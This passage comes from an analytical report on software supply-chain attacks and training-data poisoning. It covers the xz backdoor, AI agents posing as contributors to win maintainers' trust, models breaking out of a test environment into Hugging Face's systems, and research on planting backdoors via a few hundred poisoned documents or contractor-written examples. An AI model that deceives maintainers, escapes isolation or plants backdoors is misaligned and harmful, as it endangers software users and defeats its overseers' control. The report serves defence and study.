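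AI agents make a contributor's track record much easier to build, because they can do a lot of the routine work that filled Tan's two years on xz. One operator could also run many agents under different names.

Suppose that each false contributor has a 5% chance of gaining commit rights somewhere within two years. An operator with 50 false identities could expect two or three to succeed, and would have a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. They might not be, because an investigator who exposed one identity could use shared habits or accounts to find the others. AISI's agents created such links when they reused each other's accounts.

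Projects such as vLLM expect a long record of substantial work, a requirement that would protect them less if an agent could do the programming. Gooding notes that an agent can also generate and coordinate the other signals maintainers rely on, such as a contributor's history and supportive comments from users. In future, the accounts that support an attacker may well have the history that Kumar and Ens lacked.

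Agents don't shorten the time that trust takes to develop, though. Tan waited more than a year for commit rights, and a project can require the same of every newcomer, however quickly they work. During that time, an agent would have to remember what it had told people, stay in character through private conversations and avoid suspicious behaviour while it had nothing to gain from its position, and it might have to join a call. Some agents may already be able to do all this, but none of these cases tested it.

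The longest individual attack on a maintainer lasted a day and a half, while Tan's operation lasted roughly two and a half years. Mythos 5's run against PyPI took between about 10 and 34 hours. The RubyGems activity continued on and off for six weeks, but those agents weren't trying to gain anyone's trust. In AISI's simulation, the harmless contributions that came before the malicious ones had to fit within 200 turns.

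This impatience is weak evidence that agents can't be patient, because the agents had an exercise to finish and spending a year on translations would not have helped. An operator who wanted access to a particular project in two years would set a different task. That operator could also make the important decisions, such as when to ask for more authority, and leave the chores to the agent. This arrangement seems more likely to produce another attacker like Jia Tan than an agent working alone, since it needs only abilities that agents have already shown.

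### Agents that came from AI developers

In the AISI, PyPI and RubyGems cases, an AI developer or a government evaluator ran the agents. A hobby programmer, a student, a security company and the staff of two registries had to deal with them. None of these cases began with an outsider sending an agent to infiltrate an AI developer, so they are only indirect evidence about that danger.

They are still good evidence of what an outsider's agent could try. An agent that can find a maintainer, write a plausible fix and invent a supporter could do the same at PyTorch or vLLM, though it would face more and better reviewers there. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on its publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the PyPI attack and two of the other three incidents. An attacker who runs an openly published model on private computers faces no such filter.

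AI developers have sometimes been targets too. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models got in through technical flaws, not by deceiving a maintainer. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the disclosure prompted it to do so. Kitts and colleagues also report that agents used RubyGems packages while attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

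AISI takes these events as a broader warning that capable agents with privileged access inside an organisation can cause harm even if nobody outside is misusing a model. At an AI developer, such an agent is closer to an employee than to a volunteer like Tan. It doesn't need to spend two years earning a maintainer's trust, because the developer has already given it an account, a computer and code to work on.

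## Training data as a route into a model

An AI model learns from text that outsiders have written, so an outsider can influence it without an account, a job or a contact at the company that trains it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. In the later stages, together called post-training, the developer uses much smaller sets of example answers and human judgements to turn the model into a useful assistant. The training material comes from four main sources.

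| Source | Who decides what enters | What outsiders can see of the filtering | Whose trust an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Site owners, crawler operators and the developer | Everything for some open datasets, little for commercial models | Nobody's |
| Public datasets and model hubs | The publisher, then the developer who downloads the files | Whatever the publisher documents | The developer's trust in the publisher |
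| Paid suppliers and their workers | The supplier's reviewers, then the developer | Almost nothing | The supplier's |
| User feedback | The developer | Almost nothing | Nobody's, but the attacker needs accounts |

### Who controls each source

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties that share control over scraped pages. A site's owner decides whether outsiders can add text to it, the operator of a crawler (a program that copies web pages) decides which pages to copy, and the AI developer decides which copies to keep. An attacker makes none of these decisions, but can publish a lot of text and hope that some of it ends up in the training data.

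Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb, both open training datasets. The builders of these datasets publish their filters, which check features such as language, length and repetition, and estimate whether a page resembles good writing.

These filters are poor at detecting errors in well-formed documents. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Three researchers read 322 samples and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the public filters for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1%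 and 50.8% of the service's text passed, depending on which dataset's filters the researchers used. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

The publisher of a public dataset selects its contents, and developers then decide whether to rely on it. Anyone can upload a dataset to a hub such as Hugging Face, but one from an unknown account has to attract users, so the publisher's reputation matters, as it does for a software package. A developer that builds on a published model also takes on whatever the publisher trained into it, and may have no access to the original data.

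Suppliers of paid data choose their workers and check their work, usually under confidential instructions. This secrecy was one reason the theft of data from Mercor worried its customers. User feedback includes ratings of a chatbot's answers and, at some companies, the conversations themselves. Anyone with an account can contribute, but one user's ratings should count for little among millions, so an attacker would probably need many accounts that appeared unrelated. These accounts would resemble the sockpuppets that supported Tan, but the target would be a statistical process instead of a tired volunteer.

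### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Early research on poisoning focused on how much of a dataset an attacker could control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examined ten popular datasets and described two weaknesses. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, so anyone who later acquired an expired address could change what new users of the dataset downloaded. Others were built from copies of sites such as Wikipedia taken at predictable times, so a malicious edit made just beforehand might be copied before it was removed. For about $60, an attacker could have altered 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million.

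At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They supplied changes to the most popular download tool so it could check whether files still matched the originals. This addresses the first weakness, but the check can't help with a page that was already malicious when the crawler first copied it.

Researchers have since found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on the question up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned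 documents at random through each training set.

The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger was a short phrase that would make the model produce gibberish. The researchers tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

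The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion, so the documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The additional clean text probably failed to dilute the effect because larger models learn more from each example. The trigger phrase was also very rare in ordinary documents, so little in the clean text contradicted the poisoned documents.

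### How far the result reaches

The result is convincing for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, but that backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and a nuisance rather than a danger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The models tested also had not gone through the post-training that a developer would do before release.

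Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into a dataset, not producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned page would be included could make that page longer. Without that guarantee, an attacker may publish far more than 250 pages to no effect.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection. It accepts that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as secretly sending out data. This is a fair reading, and Souly and colleagues themselves list complex behaviours as an open question.

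A follow-up from October 2026 addresses the two biggest gaps, harmful behaviour and later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. The largest model produced the command for 92.7% of test requests with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, and for 10.5% with a rare string as the trigger. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

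That 0.1% amounts to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 2025 experiment. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests in a single training run with the rare trigger. The more effective trigger might have done better, but Hu and colleagues did not test it with so few documents. They showed that a dangerous backdoor can survive post-training, but not that 250 documents would plant one that works reliably.

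Hu and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They poisoned the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to try to instil an opinion, for example that one aircraft manufacturer is better than its rival. At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 experiment. This raised the model's preference for the favoured company by 11.2 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.3 points after the model was trained to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this later training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

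These results may both be right. A planted opinion affects ordinary answers, which post-training reshapes, while a hidden command appears only with a trigger that clean examples don't contain. Consistent with this explanation, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor from the previous stage. The backdoor concerned refusals of harmful requests, and the preference data also dealt with such requests. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that preference training on similar data barely affected a backdoor that concerned computer commands. Later training seems to correct mainly the behaviour it happens to cover, so it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

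The number of documents or examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour they want to implant and the stage of training, so 250 should not be treated as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026), which tested backdoors in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), again found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and successful ones became common only from about 1,000.

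The number also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how a model's general command of language declines as the share of corrupted text rises, and does not test for backdoors. An attacker with this aim needs more corrupted text to do the same damage when the dataset is larger, so the size of the dataset offers some protection.

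### Getting 250 documents into a dataset

Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted documents would get from the web into a training set. They found public comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, then replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages.

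An attacker could in principle reach about twice as many documents in Dolma 3 through comment sections as through Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the dataset's documents. At a rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. That would be a lot of work by hand, but spammers have posted comments automatically for years.

The real rate may well be lower. Many sites block automated comments in ways that don't show up in an archived copy, and a commercial developer may use a different crawler and stricter filters. Graf and colleagues also found that text planted in advertisements hardly ever reaches a training set, because the crawler doesn't capture it. Even so, their estimate suggests that a determined group could plant 250 documents, at least in an open dataset whose filters it can test in advance.

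### Attempts outside the laboratory

Since 2023, several groups have published text apparently meant for AI systems to read. Their intentions are often easier to establish than the text's effects.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and similar sources. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported NewsGuard's conclusion that the network's purpose was to influence AI models rather than human readers. This is a reasonable inference from the way the sites operate.

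NewsGuard also found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. The summary attributes this to training data, but the passage Meduza quotes from NewsGuard refers to "retrieved data". Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which is called retrieval. A false article found this way can make the answer wrong without changing the model, and the developer can fix this by blocking the site. The one-third figure is therefore poor evidence that anyone has poisoned a model's training.

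Most of the evidence from 2026 also concerns retrieval. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources. Citing a source also does not mean that the answer endorsed it.

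Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. This identifies a weakness that a propagandist can exploit by writing about things nobody else covers. It doesn't show how chatbots perform on ordinary questions, because the testers chose topics with few reliable sources.

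Timing can sometimes rule out training as the reason an AI tool repeats a false claim. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accusing a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct appeared online. Within two weeks, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That is much too soon for a normal training run to have included the video, so the tools almost certainly found the claims by searching.

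Ordinary internet users have done the same thing for fun or in protest. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts misinformation for AI systems to pick up. The group once got an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The posts read like personal accounts from unconnected people, which makes a claim look independently supported. Kumar's and Ens's complaints on the xz mailing list had the same effect.

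### Evidence that planted text reached training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for propaganda in Common Crawl and then in a model. By November 2025, the archive contained about 40,000 items from the Pravda network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier, so the network's material is available to anyone who trains on the archive. DFRLab could not test the material's effect because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023.

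DFRLab found that the model, given the opening sentence of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, could complete the rest almost word for word. The article, from January 2023, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The result shows that the model had learned the text, but not that a finished chatbot would present the story as true, since a model can also memorise a speech or a conspiracy theory that it would later criticise. RT may also have written the article only for human readers.

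The same test failed for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have seen them without memorising them. Most articles from Glassbridge, a network linked to Chinese public relations firms, did not enter the archive in readable form because of how the sites were built. Whoever ran the Jia Tan persona could read Collin's replies and adjust, but someone who publishes pages for crawlers may not learn for years whether the attempt worked.

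DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in the sense that propaganda has entered training data, along with much other false text. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern, but the comparison is misleading because those documents taught a response to a phrase that appeared almost nowhere else, whereas an article about Ukraine competes with many others on the subject. The experiment by Graf and colleagues is closer to propaganda, and most of its effect faded in the larger models.

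Poison Fountain's organisers say openly that they want to damage AI models. Futurism reported in January 2026 that, according to one source, its members work for major American AI companies. Zhang and colleagues traced output from Poison Fountain and from two tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They found that Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these three sources in the first half of 2026, including 14 from Poison Fountain. They then searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found a single page, from one of the traps. Poison Fountain's absence from FineWeb means little, because the latest material there was older than Poison Fountain.

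Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so they have no evidence that it affects models. According to public evidence, people have tried to influence models through training data, and some of their text has reached an archive developers use. Nobody has shown that such an attempt changed the behaviour of a finished commercial model.

The mix of available text may be shifting in the propagandists' favour, though. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that between 2023 and 2024, over 28% of the most important and best-maintained sources in one older web dataset completely blocked AI crawlers. The Pravda network, by contrast, gives crawlers a directory of its pages. If reputable publishers keep blocking crawlers and propagandists don't, the same filters will select from worse text, unless developers pay for the material they have lost.

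### Why a document is harder to inspect than a patch

An attacker who targets scraped data often has no maintainer to persuade and so avoids the slowest part of an attack like Tan's. But the attacker also loses the main benefit of becoming a maintainer, which is being able to publish a chosen file to every user. Someone who posts a web page cannot control who copies it, what a filter does to it or how much weight it gets in training.

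Someone who reads a training document can't see how it changed the model, as a reviewer could see a code change in a diff. The document's effect is mixed with the effects of all the other training data, so the finished model contains nothing like the commits that Collin could reread after the xz attack.

Testing the model's behaviour, the obvious alternative, misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models scored within a point of a clean one on general tests after pretraining, and matched it on ordinary command-line tasks after the later stages. *SilentCall* reports that the usual measure of progress during training showed no sign of the backdoor either.

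The results of poisoning also vary by chance. A computer that runs the same program on the same input will normally do the same thing, so an attacker can test malicious code before releasing it. In *SilentCall*, when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum, the random settings of a training run determined whether the model learned the backdoor. Someone who poisons web pages can't test the attack on the target model and may not know when its training will start. Poisoning is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who needs a particular result by a particular date, but it suits one who can publish cheaply and wait.

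Data poisoning is also harder to undo than a malicious software release. npm could take down the malicious versions of axios, and users could install a clean one. A developer can delete poisoned documents from a dataset, but this doesn't change a model already trained on them. Graf and colleagues warn that repair may require retraining from scratch, and DFRLab calls full retraining the only fix.

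DFRLab's claim is probably too strong, because further clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German, and further clean training slowly weakened that backdoor. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the extra training worked, and retraining a leading model costs far more than publishing a new version of a package. A developer with weak evidence of poisoning might reasonably hesitate to retrain.

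### Workers who earn a supplier's trust

Paid data work is the source that most resembles open-source maintenance, because it depends on trusted people. A specialist who writes example answers for a supplier has to be hired, do acceptable work and keep getting assignments. A good record may lead to more sensitive projects or to a role checking other people's answers. Someone could follow this path under a false identity, as Tan did on xz, and be paid along the way, like the North Korean workers in programming jobs.

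Hu and colleagues treat the later stages of training as safe from ordinary web users, and note that developers usually curate this data privately. This assumption is sensible for strangers, but it doesn't cover an impostor who works for a supplier. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries might infiltrate outside contractors, and that researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoning through the web.

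One worker might be able to supply enough poisoned data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, altering 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) about refusing harmful requests was enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A worker who wrote five examples a day would produce 90 in 18 working days. Producing 750, the minimum given in *SilentCall*, would take 150 working days. Both periods are much shorter than the time Tan took to gain commit rights at xz.

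This arithmetic holds only if every example gets through, which is unlikely. Post-training datasets are small enough for people to read, and a reviewer might notice the same oddity in 90 answers from one worker. Suppliers can also give the same task to several workers and compare the results. The worker may not know which developer will receive the answers or whether it will use them. If the developer later trains the model on clean data about the same subject, the backdoor may disappear.

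Human judgements are harder to check than written answers. When a worker prefers one response to another, the choice may reflect taste, carelessness or malice, and no one can tell which from a single choice. Code reviewers have the same difficulty with a flaw that could be an honest mistake. Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors by altering preference data. But the researchers changed the data directly, so those experiments don't show that a paid worker, or a user rating a chatbot's answers, could get the same changes accepted.

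A supplier's own staff may be better able than its contractors to tamper with training data. Someone who assembles the final files could change many people's work after reviewers had approved it, as Tan could with the xz release archives. There seems to be no public record of a supplier's worker or employee tampering with data. An AI developer would have trouble noticing it, because the developer sees the finished answers and usually knows little about the people who wrote them.

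## Defences and the steps they block

An AI developer could ask its data suppliers to verify their workers' identities, and an open-source project could ask its contributors to verify their own. These checks are meant to stop an attacker at the first step, gaining standing. Other defences apply later, when somebody approves, publishes, installs or runs a change. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) matches possible defences to the stages of the xz attack. Doing the same for the other cases is useful because a defence that would have stopped Tan may not protect a maintainer like Saayman.

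### Checking who contributors are

An identity check requires a contributor to prove their real name, usually with an official document. It would have made the xz operation harder, because whoever ran the Jia Tan persona would have needed convincing documents. An intelligence service could probably supply them, and North Korean workers have passed employers' checks using the stolen identities of real Americans. An identity check would not have hindered the axios attack.

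A known-contributor list relies on acquaintance instead of documents. The project accepts changes only from people on the list, and somebody already on it has to vouch for each new person. This would keep out most strangers whose first contribution is malicious, including agents like the one in AISI's test. Collin would probably have vouched for Tan within months. Kumar and Ens had nobody to vouch for them, so applying the same rule to the mailing list might have spared Collin some of the pressure.

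Such a list might also have kept out Sinan Can Demir, who had no role in the project when he exposed the agent's malware. In an LWN discussion about verifying developers, one reader objected that many contributions come from people who don't stay with a project, and that many contributors work on several. A student who wants to correct one error is unlikely to send a stranger a passport scan to do it.

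Pseudonymous contributors have more to lose. Some have employers or governments that might punish them for their work, and others want to avoid harassment. A project that collected their documents would also have to keep those documents safe, which Mercor, with far more money, may have failed to do for its contractors. Participants in the government summit that Hamer and colleagues describe went further and discussed treating a maintainer's country as a risk factor and banning software if authorities found inappropriate foreign influence in it. Rules like these would burden many honest programmers, and attackers can lie about where they live.

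A project or hosting site could instead look for suspicious behaviour, which requires no documents. But attackers are so rare that even a fairly accurate screen can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a hosting site screens a million contributors, of whom ten are malicious, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10,000 people. Even if it also catches nine of the ten attackers, only about one flagged person in 1,100 will be an attacker. Investigating everyone flagged, at half an hour each, would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 110,000.

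Nealon's searches flagged five innocent people in a sample of roughly 2,000, a false-alarm rate below 1%. At that rate, searching a million people would still produce about 2,500 false alarms.

The same screen is much more practical when a project uses it only before granting commit rights. If a project considers 20 candidates a year, a 1% false-alarm rate means wrongly flagging one person every five years. The maintainers could spend days on that case or arrange to meet the candidate. Another LWN reader argued that hostile and honest contributors differ in intent but look the same at first, so the maintainers might still reach the wrong answer.

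### Requiring a second approval

If every change needs approval from two people, an attacker has to deceive or control both of them. A participant in the industry meeting that Lin and colleagues describe recommended this rule because it removes the single point of failure that Collin had become. At xz, the rule would have stopped Tan from merging changes alone. But a second reviewer would not have seen the decisive part of the backdoor, because it was never in the repository. Reviewers also often miss flaws in the code they do see.

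The approval rule gives better protection if it covers releases and the project's own settings as well as code. In October 2026, LiteLLM's attacker could not get a change approved, so they used an owner's token to override the requirement. The rule would have been harder to defeat if no owner could turn it off alone and each approver had to confirm on a separate physical device.

Users normally have to take a project's word that it follows such a rule. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the current version of the SLSA specification provides for signed records of how a change entered a repository. The records show whether the required reviews took place and which accounts took part, and a company can refuse any package that lacks them. If Amazon had published such records for its Q extension, they would probably have shown no review of the altered version. But TanStack's records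 would have looked normal, because the attacker never merged anything.

### Checking the release

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and follows the same steps gets an identical package. Several people can then build the package independently and compare the results. If one differs, something got into that package between the source and the release.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that comparing independent builds could have exposed Tan. This would work only if the comparison started from the public repository. Linux distributions used Tan's release archive as their source, so two honest builds from it would have produced the same backdoored library. Users who built xz from the repository did not get the backdoor, as jafd (2025) pointed out in *silly premise*, a comment on LWN.

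Participants in the industry meeting disagreed about whether reproducible builds are worth the effort. Small differences, such as the time of the build, can change the output, and removing them all takes work. Some participants thought this was achievable, while others saw little value in getting the same output twice and preferred provenance records. Either reproducible builds or provenance records would have made Tan's task harder. If a hosted service had built xz directly from the repository, Tan would have had to put every part of the backdoor in the repository, where somebody might have read it.

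The TanStack attack shows the limits of provenance, because the malicious packages carried valid attestations. According to the SLSA project, these met Level 2 of its specification, the level npm's built-in attestations reach, and not Level 3 as several reports said. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, so an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name cannot get a record that names the genuine repository. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing each other and to keep its signing credentials out of their reach. TanStack's builds lacked this separation, and the project concludes that a Level 3 service would have prevented this particular attack. The project has an interest in promoting its own levels, but it concedes that they do not cover the misconfiguration that let the attacker in.

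The attestations on the malicious packages accurately named TanStack's repository, build service and release process, which had produced the packages. An attestation proves where a package came from and how it was built, as far as the build service could observe. It does not prove that the maintainers intended the result, that the source code is harmless or that the dependencies are safe. Government participants in the summit made a similar point about certifying how software is made, saying that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food.

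A user who checked that each TanStack package came from the expected build service would have accepted the malicious ones. But both build runs that published them ended in failure, and an alert for releases from failed runs could have warned the maintainers within minutes. SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since an outsider raised the alarm within about half an hour without one.

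An article on DEV Community, a publishing site for programmers, describes a similar attack on Red Hat in June 2026. The attacker used a compromised GitHub account to make Red Hat's own pipeline build and publish 32 malicious packages, again with valid attestations.

Attestations are more useful when an attacker publishes from outside the project's pipeline. The malicious PyPI version of Mistral's package did not match any release run in the company's repository. If Mistral normally supplied attestations, a user who required them could have rejected that version automatically.

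npm's optional queue for new versions, called staged publishing, adds a human decision at this point. A vendor's article on getcommit.dev argues that this would have closed the gap in both the TanStack and Red Hat attacks. For TanStack this is convincing, because the attacker had none of the maintainers' npm credentials and somebody would have had to approve 84 unexpected versions. It might not have saved axios, where the attacker controlled the lead maintainer's computer. Tan would simply have approved the release.

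### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid many bad releases by waiting a few days before updating, which gives others time to find the problem. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* that Dependabot would wait until a release was at least three days old before proposing it. Projects can choose a different delay, and security fixes are exempt.

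The case for waiting is that people find most known attacks quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, a programmer who promoted the idea in 2025, examined ten prominent attacks and found that the attacker had less than a week in eight of them. Woodruff estimated that a delay of a week or two would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 that found a similar pattern. These figures probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because both reviews cover only discovered attacks and leave out backdoors that have already gone unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay.

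Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations the company studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour delay would have blocked the malicious versions of axios. A three-day delay would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. But xz 5.6.0 was available for 34 days before Freund published his findings, so even a 30-day delay would not have blocked it.

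*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, from September 2026, measured how many projects chose a delay before it became the default. Of the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, 1,462 were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By 30 April 2026, ten months after the option became available, 135 of these (9%) had adopted it. The largest increases came in March and April, perhaps partly because of axios, though the researchers could not establish this.

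No project that adopted the delay abandoned it entirely, and the few that removed it temporarily or in part were mostly dealing with technical problems. Seven days was the most common setting, used by 64% of projects with a general delay, and the longest was 42 days. Security was a reason for 83 of the 92 adoptions with a known motive. In 43 cases, an automated checking tool had recommended the change. Adopters tended to be larger, with a median of 360 contributors compared with 179 for other projects.

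The study is good evidence that few projects add this protection unless something prompts them, so GitHub's new default will probably protect more projects than the optional setting did. The study doesn't test whether a delay stopped any attack. The default still leaves gaps. Of the 9,165 popular repositories that the researchers checked for a Dependabot configuration, 83% had none. The delay also applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. A package manager that fetches the newest version during a build needs its own minimum-age setting, which npm has offered since February 2026.

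Some programmers object to the method on principle. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argues that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports Woodruff's reply that they mostly depend on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. The cases support both of them. Security researchers found the malicious TanStack packages and LiteLLM's October release. But LiteLLM's March release was discovered because it crashed users' computers, and Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running a development version of Debian and investigated a slow login. If everyone had waited six weeks to install xz, he would not have had that slow login to investigate.

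Paterson would rather have registries hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and willing testers could examine it first, and maintainers would hear about releases they had not made. At axios, this might have given the second maintainer time to get help before anyone installed the malware. Debian's stable edition, which consists of older, tested versions, already works somewhat like this, and the xz backdoor never reached it. Woodruff agreed that such a queue would be better than individual delays, but thought it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it.

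Either kind of delay needs an exception for urgent security fixes, since attackers may exploit a known flaw within hours. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that a dishonest maintainer could claim the same exception. Tan's supporters similarly presented the backdoored version to Debian as an urgent repair.

### Limiting what malicious code can reach

Some malicious code will run despite these defences, and the damage then depends on which systems and credentials it can reach. OpenAI ran the malicious version of axios in a job that could also use its signing certificate, and LiteLLM ran Trivy alongside its publishing credentials. Both developers could have downloaded and run outside software in one job and kept the credentials in another. OpenAI would then not have had to rely on the timing of the malware. Separating the jobs protects the certificate, but a malicious component could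 still alter an app before the second job signs it.

Credentials should also permit as little as possible and expire soon. A narrower token might have kept the attacker out of Amazon Q's repository, and if LiteLLM's master key had expired within a day, it would have been useless by October. Short lifetimes don't help when malware is running inside the pipeline, as at TanStack, because it can use a credential immediately.

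GitHub also recommends preventing packages from running scripts during installation where possible. Demir took a similar precaution by testing the Mythos 5 agent's code in isolation.

None of this would have done much against the xz backdoor, which ran inside the service that decides who may log in to a server. The most effective defence against it would have been for systemd to drop its link to xz earlier.

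### Recording where training data came from

Training data has no widely used equivalent of a provenance attestation. The nearest proposal discussed at the government summit was a bill of materials for AI, modelled on the component lists that some software suppliers provide. Participants thought it would be valuable to know what information went into a model, because even public models with millions of downloads can be vulnerable to poisoning. They complained that developers don't publish their training data and that everyone who produces these lists does it differently. They also disagreed about what a list must contain, and feared that AI companies would comply as incompletely as software vendors have. One participant suggested having reviewers vet models the way some academic conferences check the code and data behind a paper.

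A useful record would include where each document came from, when the developer collected it and which filters it passed. For examples written by paid workers, it would also list who wrote each one and anyone who later changed it. The developer would need to record which models it trained on each item, and store a digital fingerprint of each file to detect later changes.

Such a record would mainly help after a developer became suspicious. Suppose a supplier discovers that one of its workers used a false identity and wrote 90 examples about refusing harmful requests. A good record would let the developer find those examples within minutes and see which models were trained on them. Otherwise, it might have to discard everything the supplier had delivered. It would have to repair or retrain the affected models in either case.

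The record would rarely stop a poisoned web page from getting in. It would accurately show which address the page came from and on what date, just as TanStack's attestations accurately described its builds. A developer could use the address to exclude known propaganda networks, but not a malicious comment on a reputable site.

### Whether money would have stopped Jia Tan

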